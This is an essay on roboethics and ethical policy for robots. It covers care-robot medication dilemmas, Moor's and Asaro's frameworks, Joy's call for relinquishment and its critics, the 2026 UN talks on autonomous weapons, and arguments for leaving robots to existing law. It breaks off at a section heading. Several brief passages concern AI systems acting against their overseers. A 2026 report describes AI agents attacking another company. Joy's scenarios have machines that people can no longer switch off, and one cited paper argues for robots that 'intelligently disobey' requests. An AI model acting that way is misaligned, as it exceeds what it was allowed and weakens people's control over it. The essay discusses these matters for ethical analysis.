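# Should robots and their makers be bound by ethical policy?

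## What roboethics is and how the main positions arose

Roboethics is the ethics of the people who design, make, sell and use robots. It took shape in the early 2000s, as engineers moved from industrial machines for trained operators to machines that would work among the general public. Researchers in a related field, machine ethics, try to give the machines themselves procedures for choosing acceptable actions. A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, selects actions by computation and acts physically on the world. The roboticist George Bekey defined it more briefly, in the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), as a machine that "senses, thinks and acts". People in and around these fields disagree about ethical policy, meaning any rule that limits how people make robots or how robots behave, from a voluntary pledge or professional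 code to a technical standard or a law.

### The patient who refuses her medicine

A common example is a robot that reminds an elderly person to take medicine. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) simulated one version in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*. The resident snoozes the reminder once and then acknowledges it, but the robot's sensors show that she has not taken the dose. The robot has three options. It can immediately report the lapse to a care worker off site, which protects her health but somewhat reduces her independence. It can log the event and reset its timer, which respects her choice but may leave her worse off. Or it can remind her again, although a robot that only ever reminds her achieves the same result as one that logs the refusal and moves on.

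Quite possibly nobody decided which of these the robot should do. *Robotics in Elderly Healthcare* (2023), a review of 20 research projects, raises the refused dose as a case that a care robot's software has to handle, but the projects themselves concentrated on technical weaknesses and on better cameras, sensors and displays. If no one decides how the robot should respond, it will follow whatever default a programmer left in the timer.

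The maker might decide how a care robot weighs a resident's autonomy against her wellbeing. Ramanayake and Nallur gave their simulated robot two fixed rules: it must not disobey the resident, and it must report when she acknowledges a reminder but skips the dose. They also made the weights given to her autonomy and wellbeing adjustable, so that a care home could tune the robot. Alternatively, the law and the professions might decide, since they already have a position on human carers. Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics 4.0*, summarise the nurses' code, under which a patient may refuse any treatment and the nurse should respect the refusal, with some room for doubt where illness has impaired the patient's judgement.

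*ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) argues that a service robot cannot be truly ethical unless the robot itself deliberates over the implications of its actions, and that it should sometimes "intelligently disobey" a request. The philosopher Susan Anderson and her co-author Michael Anderson had already reported in Scientific American in 2010 that they had given a robot an ethical principle for working out how often to remind a patient to take medicine. The robot uses it to weigh three duties, which UConn Today's *The Ethical Robot* lists as making sure the patient gets the medicine's benefit, preventing the harm of going without it, and respecting the patient's autonomy. From facts about the drug, such as how long its benefit takes to fade, the robot calculates how far each duty is satisfied or violated as time passes. According to Moral Machines' *Machine Ethics in Scientific American*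 (2010), it alerts the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit.

Even here, people made most of the decisions. In the method Anderson and Anderson (2007) describe in *Machine Ethics*, the machine derives its principle from examples of correct ethical judgements, but someone has to supply the examples and decide which judgements are correct.

In surveys, outsiders tend to side with the patient, though with reservations. Soares and colleagues gave 524 people, most of them Brazilian or Portuguese, one of eight short stories in which a human or robot carer faces a patient's refusal. Respondents found it more acceptable for the carer to respect the refusal than to override it, but they rated the respectful carer as less competent and less trustworthy, as well as warmer. Soares and colleagues also summarise earlier experiments by Laakasuo's team in which the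 carer had orders to medicate the patient by force. Participants condemned a robot that used force more than a human who did, but judged the two alike when they did not use force. All of these findings come from people reading about robots. Soares and colleagues also recruited through acquaintances and social networks, and dropped 317 of their original 841 participants for missing answers or failed attention checks.

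In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings* (2025), every group of stakeholders in actual care homes likewise put the resident's autonomy above the value of care when considering therapy sessions. Every group except the residents wanted the robot to try persuasion first. As one relative said, "It should motivate but not decide." Autonomy did not always take priority, because it conflicted with safety when staff might be unable to find a resident afterwards. Critical care nurses in *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement* set much stricter limits. They accepted robots only under supervision, and one thought that a robot should not give medication at all for now.

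There is fair agreement that the refusal counts, but much less on when the robot should call for help. None of this evidence shows who should program the answer into the robot.

### What "robot ethics" can mean

Part of the difficulty is that people use one phrase for several subjects. *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic* (Asaro, 2006) separates three: the ethical systems that designers build into robots, the ethics of the people who design and use robots, and the ethics of how people treat robots. In the medicine robot, the built-in system is the procedure that chooses between reminding and reporting. The ethics of designers and users covers whether a company should sell the robot to an understaffed home. The ethics of how people treat robots would apply if a resident started hitting it.

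Asaro wanted a single framework for all three. He proposed treating robots as parts of socio-technical systems, which include both people and machines, and asking how responsibility should be divided across the whole system. His reason was that a robot ethic should above all prevent harm, and should also stop people from avoiding responsibility for what they do through machines. He thought people would be strongly tempted to call robots moral agents too early, which would give the robots' owners and makers an excuse. He argued that designers choose the ethical scheme in any robot, and that if a robot learns its scheme, they are still responsible for the learning method.

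Asaro also thought that the law was a better place to start than moral philosophy, because no moral theory is generally accepted, while courts settle questions of responsibility every day. He thought legal requirements would probably be the first thing to compel engineers to build ethical robots. He conceded that legal and moral responsibility are different, so his argument supports law only as a starting point.

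Asaro placed robots on a continuum that runs from amoral tools to full moral agents, with children as the familiar example of something in between. The philosopher James Moor preferred distinct kinds. In 2009 Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, distinguished the following:

- An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's examples include a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time and the robot camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the exploitation of child riders.
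- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. A cash machine that checks the balance and pays out the right amount is one.
- An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information in a range of situations, apply general principles to it and work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict.
- A full ethical agent does all this and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Normal adult humans are the main example.

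A pill box that beeps is an ethical impact agent. If it also locks to prevent a double dose, it is an implicit ethical agent. The Andersons were aiming for an explicit ethical agent within a single narrow task. Moor thought this was the right target for the field because it was interesting enough to matter and didn't depend on consciousness, which machines might never have. He also cautioned that even if a robot were perfectly competent to choose somebody's next meal, that person could justifiably prefer to choose it herself, a point that bears directly on the refused dose.

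Some philosophers reject all of Moor's categories of ethical agent except the highest. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that the "weaker" ones are not agents at all. If he is right, "the robot decided" is only shorthand for what people set it up to do. Moor's scheme has lasted nonetheless, and Czyszczoń (2025) tested whether its four categories are useful to regulators under the European Union's AI Act. Most builders use "artificial moral agent" to mean a machine that takes moral considerations into account when it selects actions, whether or not it understands them. That definition is compatible with both Moor's view and Wandmacher's.

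### Asimov's laws and the moral theories

Long before anyone built such a machine, Isaac Asimov had written rules for one. His Three Laws of Robotics first appeared in the 1942 story *Runaround*:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, or through inaction allow one to come to harm.
2. A robot must obey orders from human beings, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot must preserve itself, unless doing so conflicts with the First or Second Law.

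Asimov later added a law that forbids robots to harm humanity or, through inaction, let it come to harm. In the medicine case, the laws override the patient's refusal. The Second Law requires the robot to obey her, but if a missed dose would harm her, the First Law takes precedence and forbids the robot to do nothing. Moor saw a more general problem, which is that the First Law, taken literally, might oblige robots to roam the world preventing harm.

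Later builders have mostly turned to the theories that philosophers use for people. Four recur.

- Consequentialism judges an act only by its consequences. Utilitarianism is the best-known version.
- Deontology judges an act by duty, and looks at the nature of the act and the will behind it rather than at the goal achieved.
- Contractualism takes the right rules to be those that rational agents would agree on in an imaginary contract.
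- Virtue ethics starts from character, and holds that a good person finds the balance between two vices, one of excess and one of deficiency.

The theories may disagree about the pill. A consequentialist wants to know how much a missed dose matters, while a deontologist may think the patient's right to refuse it settles the question.

### Sanremo and the EURON Roadmap

Roboticists organised the debate themselves because they were worried by what had happened to other sciences. Veruggio (2005), in *The Birth of Roboethics*, pointed to nuclear physics and genetic engineering, where researchers had faced the ethics of their applications only under the pressure of dramatic events. Joseph Rotblat, the nuclear physicist and Nobel laureate, had already spoken against intelligent machines that can copy themselves. In 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had warned in *Wired* that robotics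 was among the technologies threatening to make humans an endangered species. By contrast, J. Storrs Hall of the Foresight Institute argued that if people can build machines morally better than themselves, they have a duty to do so.

Veruggio, an Italian roboticist, coined the word "roboethics" in 2002. In January 2004 his Scuola di Robotica and partners from Pisa and Rome, one of them a theological institute, held the First International Symposium on Roboethics in Sanremo. Philosophers, lawyers, sociologists and anthropologists joined robot scientists for two days. The programme, preserved in IRI's *Roboethics*, ranged from robots that help humans to "Robots beyond Humans". A month later the participants in a robot fair in Fukuoka, Japan, signed a World Robot Declaration, in which they looked forward to robots as partners in a safe and peaceful society. That year the robotics society of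 the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, also set up a technical committee on roboethics.

The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui identified three attitudes among the roboticists at Sanremo. Some were not interested in ethics. They saw their work as strictly technical and felt no social or moral responsibility in doing it. Others had short-term concerns, such as whether a robot was good or bad by existing values, whether it would respect social conventions, and whether it would help people such as the elderly. A third group had long-term concerns, by which Cerqui meant questions about inequality between rich and poor countries or between young and old, not the superintelligent machines of present debates. This group asked, for example, whether industrialised countries should develop robotics differently so that poorer ones gain more from it. She thought an unspoken question about what robots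 are for lay behind these concerns.

Cerqui didn't count how many people held each view, and people with no interest in ethics are unlikely to attend an ethics symposium. She noted that the values the short-term group appealed to were the contemporary values of industrialised countries, not fixed standards.

EURON, the European robotics research network, funded a workshop in Genoa in February and March 2006 that led to the *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (Veruggio, 2006), published that July. More than 50 scientists and technologists contributed to it. They looked about ten years ahead and put off questions of robot consciousness, free will and rights as premature. They focused on the human ethics of designers, manufacturers and users, not an artificial ethics inside the machine. They did not dismiss artificial ethics, but they thought nobody could put ethics into a robot's control system until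 roboethics had taken root in society. They also declined to issue a declaration of principles, saying they had no mandate for one.

The contributors could not agree on what a robot is, and they recorded four views.

The simplest view is that robots are only machines, however sophisticated, and are never more autonomous than their designers make them, so roboethics is a branch of engineering ethics. The theologian José Maria Galván argued that robots have an ethical dimension of their own, because technology is one of the things that sets humans apart from animals, and robots, like language, extend human powers to do good. The philosopher Luciano Floridi treated artificial agents as moral agents in a limited sense. In his view, even a machine without a mind can do good or evil and have good or evil done to it. Storrs Hall took the boldest position, that robots will become a new species that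 exceeds humanity in morality as well as intellect.

If robots are only machines, rules for engineers and manufacturers may be enough, but if Floridi is right, the machine's own conduct needs standards too. In *Roboethics*, Veruggio and Operto (2006) also contrasted a European literature full of rebellious automata with a Japanese mythology in which machines are always friendly. They gave no evidence for this sweeping claim, but it explains why they expected people in different countries to start from different assumptions.

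### What counts as policy

The Roadmap also reproduces a list of instruments from Kathinka Evers's report for the European Commission. The list is useful because people who call for "ethical rules for robots" often have quite different instruments in mind. All the examples below except the one for a resolution come from the Roadmap.

| Instrument | What it is | How far it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
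| Oath or pledge | A personal promise | The conscience of whoever takes it | Student Pugwash USA's pledge for young scientists |
| Code or guideline | Written rules or principles of conduct | Those who work under it | Research codes that require doing no harm |
| Appeal | An earnest request for support | Nobody | A call to German chemists to oppose racism (2000) |
| Recommendation | Advice, sometimes forceful | Nobody, legally or morally | Council of Europe advice on university research (2000) |
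| Manifesto | A public declaration of aims or opinions | Nobody formally | Russell–Einstein Manifesto (1955) |
| Statement or declaration | A formal account of facts or norms | Anything from weak moral force to law, once states ratify it | United Nations declarations |
| Resolution | A formal opinion, usually after a vote | Depends on the body that votes | European Parliament on civil law rules for robotics (2017) |
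| Convention | An agreement, often between states | States that ratify it | Oviedo Convention on biomedicine (1997) |
| Charter | A founding document, or a grant of rights | Legal force, with sanctions in principle | Charter of the United Nations |
| Law | Principles that a government sets and courts enforce | Everyone under that government | European Union rules on personal data |

The items on the list do not get steadily stronger, and a grand title does not guarantee much effect. South Korea's government announced a Robot Ethics Charter in 2007, but ten years later IRI could find no reference to it. The list also omits technical standards, although one applies directly to the medicine robot. In 2014 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 13482, which sets safety requirements for personal care robots.

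### Robots now, and the range of positions

The Roadmap's ten-year period ended in 2016, and much of what its contributors listed is now routine. Robots weld and assemble in factories, assist surgeons and clean floors, and driverless cars carry passengers in some cities. Care work is further behind. *Robotics in Elderly Healthcare* described the use of AI in elderly care robots as at an early stage in 2023, and in 2025 the care-home participants were considering a machine that would remind residents about therapy and perhaps accompany them to the room. Some newer robots take direction from a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text and can turn a spoken request into steps for the robot to carry out. Such a robot can respond to a refusal that its programmers did not foresee, but it may do so in a way they did not choose.

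Positions on ethical policy range from giving up some robotics research to building ethics into robots. Some people favour relinquishment, the deliberate abandonment of a line of research because its expected dangers are too great. Others see robots as ordinary machines and think ordinary engineering practice and existing law are enough. The Roadmap's contributors and many lawmakers want ethical policy to bind the people who design, make and use robots. Some engineers want the robot itself to apply a moral theory. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* (2015) describes a consequentialist machine that a philosopher judged to be ethical in a limited sense. Others would settle for a robot that imitates acceptable human conduct closely enough, an aim that a writer in Philosophy Now's *Will Robots Need Their Own Ethics* suggested calling "paraethics".

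## Stopping or refusing robotics research

Some people think the best policy for a dangerous robot is not to build it, but they can mean different things by that. Bill Joy wanted researchers in whole fields to hold back. Campaigners against autonomous weapons want states to prohibit only certain robots. Some researchers refuse to do certain work themselves without asking others to do the same. A general halt to robotics would put an end to the medicine robot, but a ban on autonomous weapons would not affect it, and an engineer who refuses military money could still work on it.

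### Joy's argument for a general halt

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, treated robotics together with genetic engineering and nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of molecules. He had worked on the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and spent 20 years trying to make computers more reliable, so he was hardly opposed to technology. But he expected computers to be a million times as powerful by 2030 as the personal computers of 2000. He thought this could make an intelligent robot possible, and that it was only a small step from there to a robot that makes evolved copies of itself.

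1. **Self-replication.** A bomb explodes only once, but a machine that copies itself can become many and quickly get out of control.
2. **Wide access.** Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information. Joy thought that knowledge alone would be enough to misuse the new technologies, which would put mass destruction within reach of individuals and small groups.
3. **Irreversible loss.** Nobody recovers from extinction. Nor can anyone take back an idea once it is out, because people can copy it freely, whereas they have to mine and refine uranium.
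4. **No adequate defence.** Joy expected any shield against these technologies to come too late or to be as dangerous as the threat. A protective swarm of tiny machines, for example, might attack the living things it was meant to protect.
5. **A precedent.** The United States gave up developing biological weapons unilaterally, and conventions against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. In Joy's account, Americans realised that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy afterwards, so developing them would have made the country less safe.

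He concluded that the only realistic option was relinquishment, which would mean limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

Joy took seriously a scenario in which robots endanger people without being malicious. People hand over one decision after another because machines decide better, until switching the machines off would amount to suicide. He had read it in a preprint of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which quoted Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people. Joy found it hard to admit that he saw some merit in the passage. He also drew on the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected superior robots to compete for matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford what they need to live.

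The premises fit some of Joy's technologies better than others. Wide access is a serious worry with an engineered disease, but somebody who knows how to build a robot still needs motors, chips, batteries and probably a factory. No robot yet makes copies of itself without people to supply the parts. The scenarios of dependence and competition don't involve small groups, and a ban on dangerous knowledge would be poorly suited to keeping a society from gradually giving up its own decisions.

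The precedent is also weaker than Joy made it sound. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention and then ran a large secret programme in breach of it, and the convention provided for no routine inspections that might have exposed the programme. Joy admitted that verification would be difficult. Companies were developing the new technologies commercially, so inspectors would have to look inside businesses on an unprecedented scale, with some loss of privacy and trade secrecy. He also wanted scientists to take something like the Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle on colleagues when necessary.

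### Three replies to Joy

Max More, a philosopher of the transhumanist movement, attacked the idea that the world could give up robotics research as it had given up biological weapons. He argued that relinquishment would be either unenforceable or tyrannical. If it relied on goodwill, somebody would carry on in secret, and governments strict enough to prevent that would need intolerable powers over everyone else. The strength of this objection depends on how much Joy wanted to stop. It is strong against a general halt to robotics, because a laboratory that works on dangerous robot software looks much like any other office. It is much weaker against a ban on a recognisable product, because inspectors who know what they are looking for don't need such powers, as inspections of chemical plants already show.

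Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, accepted that the dangers were real. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) wrote that he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought such technologies impossible. But he thought Joy's remedy was too broad. Nanotechnology, for instance, results from miniaturisation across countless projects with different goals, so nobody could close it down as a single programme. If governments banned it, he argued, work would continue underground, and only the least responsible people would have the deadly expertise. The sick would also lose treatments that the same research might have produced. He also thought that giving up technological advance would be economic suicide for any country that did it.

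Kurzweil favoured what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. His main example was a proposed guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, that engineers give up building things that can replicate in a natural environment. He also described a design by Ralph Merkle in which a replicating machine gets its replication instructions from a secure central server instead of carrying them itself. A comparable rule for robotics might allow a factory robot to assemble other robots but forbid giving it everything it needs to do so unsupervised.

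Kurzweil also challenged Joy's pessimism about defences, using computer viruses as a test case. These copy themselves too, yet he put their damage at less than a tenth of 1 percent of the benefit people get from computers and networks, though he gave no calculation for the figure. A bigger problem is that people learned to fight computer viruses by suffering from them, while Joy argued that some accidents would be irreversible and leave no chance to learn. Kurzweil replied that people would respond far more intensely to anything lethal. This prediction may well be right, but the history of computer viruses cannot confirm it.

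Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, rejected the more basic assumption that people can tell in advance which technologies to forgo. In the excerpts printed in Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he pointed out that even with hindsight, nobody can say whether cars have been good or bad for society on balance. He also denied that faster chips would necessarily make machines smarter, let alone able to replicate. He wanted to wait and see whether the dangers were supported by more than imagination.

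The comparison with cars is weaker than it seems, because judging cars requires weighing many effects against each other, while extinction would plainly be bad. Joy did need some idea of how likely extinction was, and his evidence for that was weak. He cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity a "better than even chance of making it through", but neither figure is an estimate of the danger from robots. However, Dertouzos's doubts about smarter machines also look weaker now. More computing power has helped produce far more capable AI, though it has not led to robots that reproduce.

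The precautionary principle, which the EURON Roadmap brought into roboethics, is also a reason not to wait for evidence. In its usual form, it requires people to guard against serious harm even before science has established that the harm will occur. Joy could use it to answer Dertouzos, since it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is complete.

However, the principle doesn't fully justify the halt Joy wants, because testing a robot before sale, keeping it away from children and fitting an off switch are also precautions. The principle also needs a threshold of plausibility, since people can imagine a disaster for almost any machine, even one that reminds patients to take their pills. Stopping research carries risks too, as Kurzweil's point about lost treatments shows. Anyone who applies the principle consistently must therefore compare the dangers of continuing with those of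 stopping, which is the kind of judgement Dertouzos thought people make badly.

In 2026 some companies paused part of their own work, though on AI models rather than robots. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its AI agents attacked another company. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic announced a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. OpenAI paused training again in September, according to the Associated Press. Companies can evidently stop quickly when their own systems have just caused trouble. But they chose what to stop and when to restart, and their pauses did not bind competitors, so these episodes are poor evidence that a whole field would stop before anything had gone wrong.

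### The case for banning autonomous weapons

A ban on one kind of robot is closer to Kurzweil's proposal than to Joy's. The main candidate for such a ban is the autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who launches one may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A drone is not an autonomous weapon if a human operator chooses its targets remotely, and some autonomous weapons use no AI.

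Much of the case for a ban rests on the laws of war. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. They may not attack soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, said in WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) that present technology cannot read context as a person can, so she thought the risk of misidentifying a target was very high.

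Human rights groups that support a ban also warn, according to WGCU, that the technology is becoming cheap and easy to use, and that terrorists or repressive police forces could acquire it. Somebody could in theory program a swarm of drones to kill everyone carrying a poster. Joy's premise about wide access is more convincing here than in his essay because the only intelligence a small drone needs is the ability to recognise its victims.

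Autonomous weapons also face a moral objection, which would remain even if they made no mistakes. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that allowing fully autonomous weapons to kill would cross "a moral red line". On this view, a person should make any decision to end a life and be responsible for it. The technical and moral objections lead to different policies, because better sensors might eventually solve the problem of misidentification but could not meet Guterres's objection.

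The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. For other autonomous weapons, it calls for limits on the types of target, the area and duration of an attack, the scale of use and the situations in which forces may use them. A system that shoots down incoming missiles near a warship might therefore remain legal. The ICRC's favourite precedent is the protocol against blinding lasers, which states agreed in 1995, before such weapons had become widespread.

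It is unclear how far autonomous weapons have spread. The ICRC says they are in use on the battlefield. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that experts knew of no confirmed case in which a fully autonomous weapon had directly targeted humans. Activists quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) say armed drones able to strike independently have been deployed in some conflict zones. These claims may all be true, because an autonomous weapon can attack vehicles or other drones rather than people, and outsiders often cannot tell how much a human operator did in a particular attack. If no fully autonomous weapon has yet targeted people, the comparison with blinding lasers still partly holds.

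### The case against a ban

The governments that oppose a treaty say that the existing laws of war already apply in full to these weapons. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting in September that he saw no convincing argument for preventive prohibitions. He accepted that humans must keep control over the weapons but thought each state should decide how.

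In a paper summarised by the Bulgarian article *Машина не трябва да решава дали човек да умре*, the United States argued that nobody has shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate or excessively harmful. It said that states could adopt non-binding rules sooner than a treaty and update them faster as technology changed, while a treaty would create separate legal regimes for the countries that ratified it and those that did not. It also claimed that autonomous functions, used appropriately, can help armed forces comply with the law and reduce the danger to civilians. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has gone further and argued that robots could fight more lawfully than human soldiers.

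The ICRC answers that promoters of new weapons often promise more precise and humane warfare, yet today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts have brought widespread devastation. That is a fair reason for scepticism, but those conflicts involved many kinds of weapon, so they don't show what effect autonomy itself had. The American claim is also limited, because it concerns "appropriate" use, and the governments and armed groups that most worry campaigners are unlikely to restrict themselves to that. Neither side has a comparison of civilian deaths from autonomous and human-controlled weapons in similar attacks, which would settle the matter.

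Türkiye raised objections that matter more directly to researchers. According to a transcript published by the United Nations, its delegate said that the experts' work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. She also insisted that nothing in it should restrict legitimate research and industrial activity, or oblige anyone to share source code or training data. A treaty could probably respect much of what she asked for. The software that helps a drone navigate or recognise objects also has civilian uses, and the ban on blinding lasers did not require people to stop researching lasers.

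### Where the UN talks stand

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols already cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

From 2024 to 2026 a group of governmental experts met for a total of 30 days to work out the elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it should be binding. The common ground in their December 2025 draft, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), was modest. The draft would have had states refrain from making or acquiring autonomous weapons that they cannot use within the laws of war, and it called for human judgement and control appropriate to the context. An opponent of new law could accept the first rule fairly easily, since using such a weapon is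 already illegal.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, the report covers human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and responsibility and accountability. The experts also agreed on a working description of the weapons based on what a system can do, not what its makers designed it to do. The chair explained that a weapon still counts if people give it a category of targets and it selects among them. This is different from people picking a particular group of targets themselves, such as one enemy formation. Austria's delegate welcomed the agreement but complained that a few delegations had forced major last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had been removed.

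Supporters of a treaty hoped to turn this report into negotiations at the convention's review conference in Geneva, which began on 16 November. The UN General Assembly, in resolution 80/57, had asked the parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation", and in October 2026, 163 states backed a further call to negotiate. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to write a new protocol. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, formally proposed negotiations. The United States instead suggested five years of work on a non-binding document.

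The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reported that Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and that negotiators spent hours overnight on a handful of words. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported that some delegations would not accept one of them, "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument instead. The experts will work on it in 2027 and 2028 and recommend its legal form in 2028.

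As of December 2026, there is no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons and no commitment to write a binding one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the new mandate a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. But Rain Liivoja, a director of the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, said in The Standard's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* that there would likely be no treaty by the end of 2028.

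*US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports the campaigners' count of 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against, but the dozen include the United States, Russia and Israel. Supporters could leave the convention and negotiate elsewhere, perhaps in the UN General Assembly. Countries frustrated by slow talks on landmines did something similar and produced the Ottawa Convention. The United States never ratified it, but according to WGCU it stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpiles over time. A treaty without the main military powers might therefore influence them somewhat, but it would not bind the countries most likely to build the weapons.

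### Refusing military work

A researcher who objects to military robots can act without waiting for 128 governments to agree. Benjamin Kuipers, an American computer scientist who works on robotics, explained why he refuses military money in an essay called *Why don't I take military funding?* He was a conscientious objector during the Vietnam War and became a Quaker. He believes that only non-violent ways of resolving conflict can protect his country in the long run, because military action inevitably harms civilians and so creates new threats. He also calls his refusal a testimony, meant to show younger researchers that they can succeed in the field without military money.

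Joy described a more conditional refusal. He worked on making software reliable because he believed this made the world safer, and wrote that he would be morally obliged to stop if he came to believe the opposite, which he could imagine happening. He also cited Hans Bethe, a senior member of the Manhattan Project, who had called on all scientists to stop work on weapons of mass destruction.

The usual objection is that someone else will do the work anyway, as has often happened. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in 1944, once it was clear that Germany was not close to an atomic bomb, and his colleagues finished the bomb without him. Joy observed that the project continued after Germany's defeat, although some of the physicists felt that perhaps it should stop. An engineer who turns down a contract for an autonomous drone can likewise expect someone else to build it. The replacement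 may even be less careful about civilians, a risk that applies Kurzweil's warning about driving research underground to an individual's refusal.

This objection defeats one possible reason for refusing, the hope of preventing the weapon single-handedly, but it has little effect on Kuipers's reasons. His testimony can show students that another career is possible even if the army gets its robot. The fact that someone else would do a thing also doesn't make it right. If it did, a person could justify taking part in almost any wrong that enough other people were willing to commit.

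Kuipers's view that only non-violence works in the long run is more open to objection. Someone who believes that a country under attack may defend itself with weapons will not accept it, and may think that a good engineer has a duty to help make those weapons more discriminating. They could still refuse to work on weapons that choose their own human targets while helping with a remotely operated drone or a robot that clears mines. Refusing military funding also doesn't keep research from the military, since armed forces can read published papers.

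The objection also assumes that replacements are easy to find. One engineer is usually easy to replace, but it is harder to replace many people with scarce skills who refuse together, or whole companies that refuse. Some robot makers, for example, have pledged not to weaponise their general-purpose robots.

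## Treating robots as ordinary machines that need no special ethics

Some engineers hold that robots are machines like any other, and that their makers and users need only the ethics, safety rules and laws that already apply to machines. Cerqui met a version of this attitude at Sanremo, among the roboticists who saw their work as strictly technical. But someone can hold this position and still care a great deal about harm, while doubting that a special ethics of robots would prevent any. They can also refuse to build military robots, just as they might refuse to design an ordinary rifle.

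### Loughlin's oven and cook

In *Robot ethics and bad workmen*, an editorial for the journal *Industrial Robot*, Loughlin (2011) asked why anyone should think of a robot and its maker differently from an oven and a cook. He made the same comparison with a computer-controlled machine tool and its machinist, and with a climate-control system and the gardener in charge of acres of greenhouses. He was replying to the roboticist Alan Winfield, whose ideas for ethical roboticists he found laudable but "a tad optimistic".

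His best example is a greenhouse control system. It measures the temperature, calculates a response and opens the vents, so it arguably counts as a robot already, yet there is no movement for greenhouse ethics.

Loughlin made two arguments. One is the neutrality thesis, the claim that people's use of technology can be good or bad but technology itself cannot. He thought that whether a mobile phone, a robot welder or even a military robot is ethical depends on the intent of the person controlling it. He wrote that a bad workman blames his tools, and that people who use technology unethically cannot blame the technology.

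He also argues that ethical codes reach the wrong people. He had recently filled in a visa application that asked whether he had ever committed an act of terrorism. He assumed that very few people had answered yes and that the question had not made the country much safer. He thinks robot ethics has the same problem, because "those that comply are not the ones you need to worry about", while everyone else will disregard the code.

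The two arguments are independent. Someone could accept that robots are neutral and still want a strict code for the people who use them, or think that machines embody values but codes are a waste of time.

### Leaving robots to existing law

Others reach a similar conclusion on policy grounds, arguing that general law already covers robots. The maker of a dangerous robot faces the same kind of lawsuit as the maker of a dangerous oven, and an employer must protect workers' hands from a robot arm just as it must from a press.

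The policy analyst Adam Thierer applied this reasoning to robots in Robohub's *Problems with precautionary principle-minded tech regulation & a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014). He favoured "permissionless innovation", which lets people build and sell new things without prior approval. He argued that governments should consider innovators "innocent until proven guilty" and deal with any harm through product liability, contracts and tort law, the law of civil claims for injury. He allowed an exception where a thorough cost-benefit analysis shows a clear need for immediate restraints.

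Thierer also worries that early rules stop people from finding out what a technology can do. Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation* quotes him as saying that strict precaution would have banned planes, trains and cars, because the early ones were risky and only trial and error made them safer. Early rules can also tie the law to a particular design. In November 2025 two American senators introduced the Humanoid ROBOT Act, which covers robots with a human form or "any configuration that resembles a human silhouette". The Foundation for American Innovation's *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is* (2026) points out that robots with two arms on a wheeled base have recently become popular. A court would have to decide whether these resemble a human silhouette, even though they could leak data just as easily as robots with legs.

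Thierer was still making his case in 2025, according to RealClearPolicy's *Regulation and the Case for Permissionless Innovation* (2025). *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, attacks the broader assumption that rapid technological change demands rapid lawmaking. It accepts that new law is sometimes sensible but argues that "more often, the instinct to legislate outruns its justification". However, it covers technology in general, and the views of a policy analyst and a law journal article are weak evidence of what roboticists think.

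### What 57 roboticists thought

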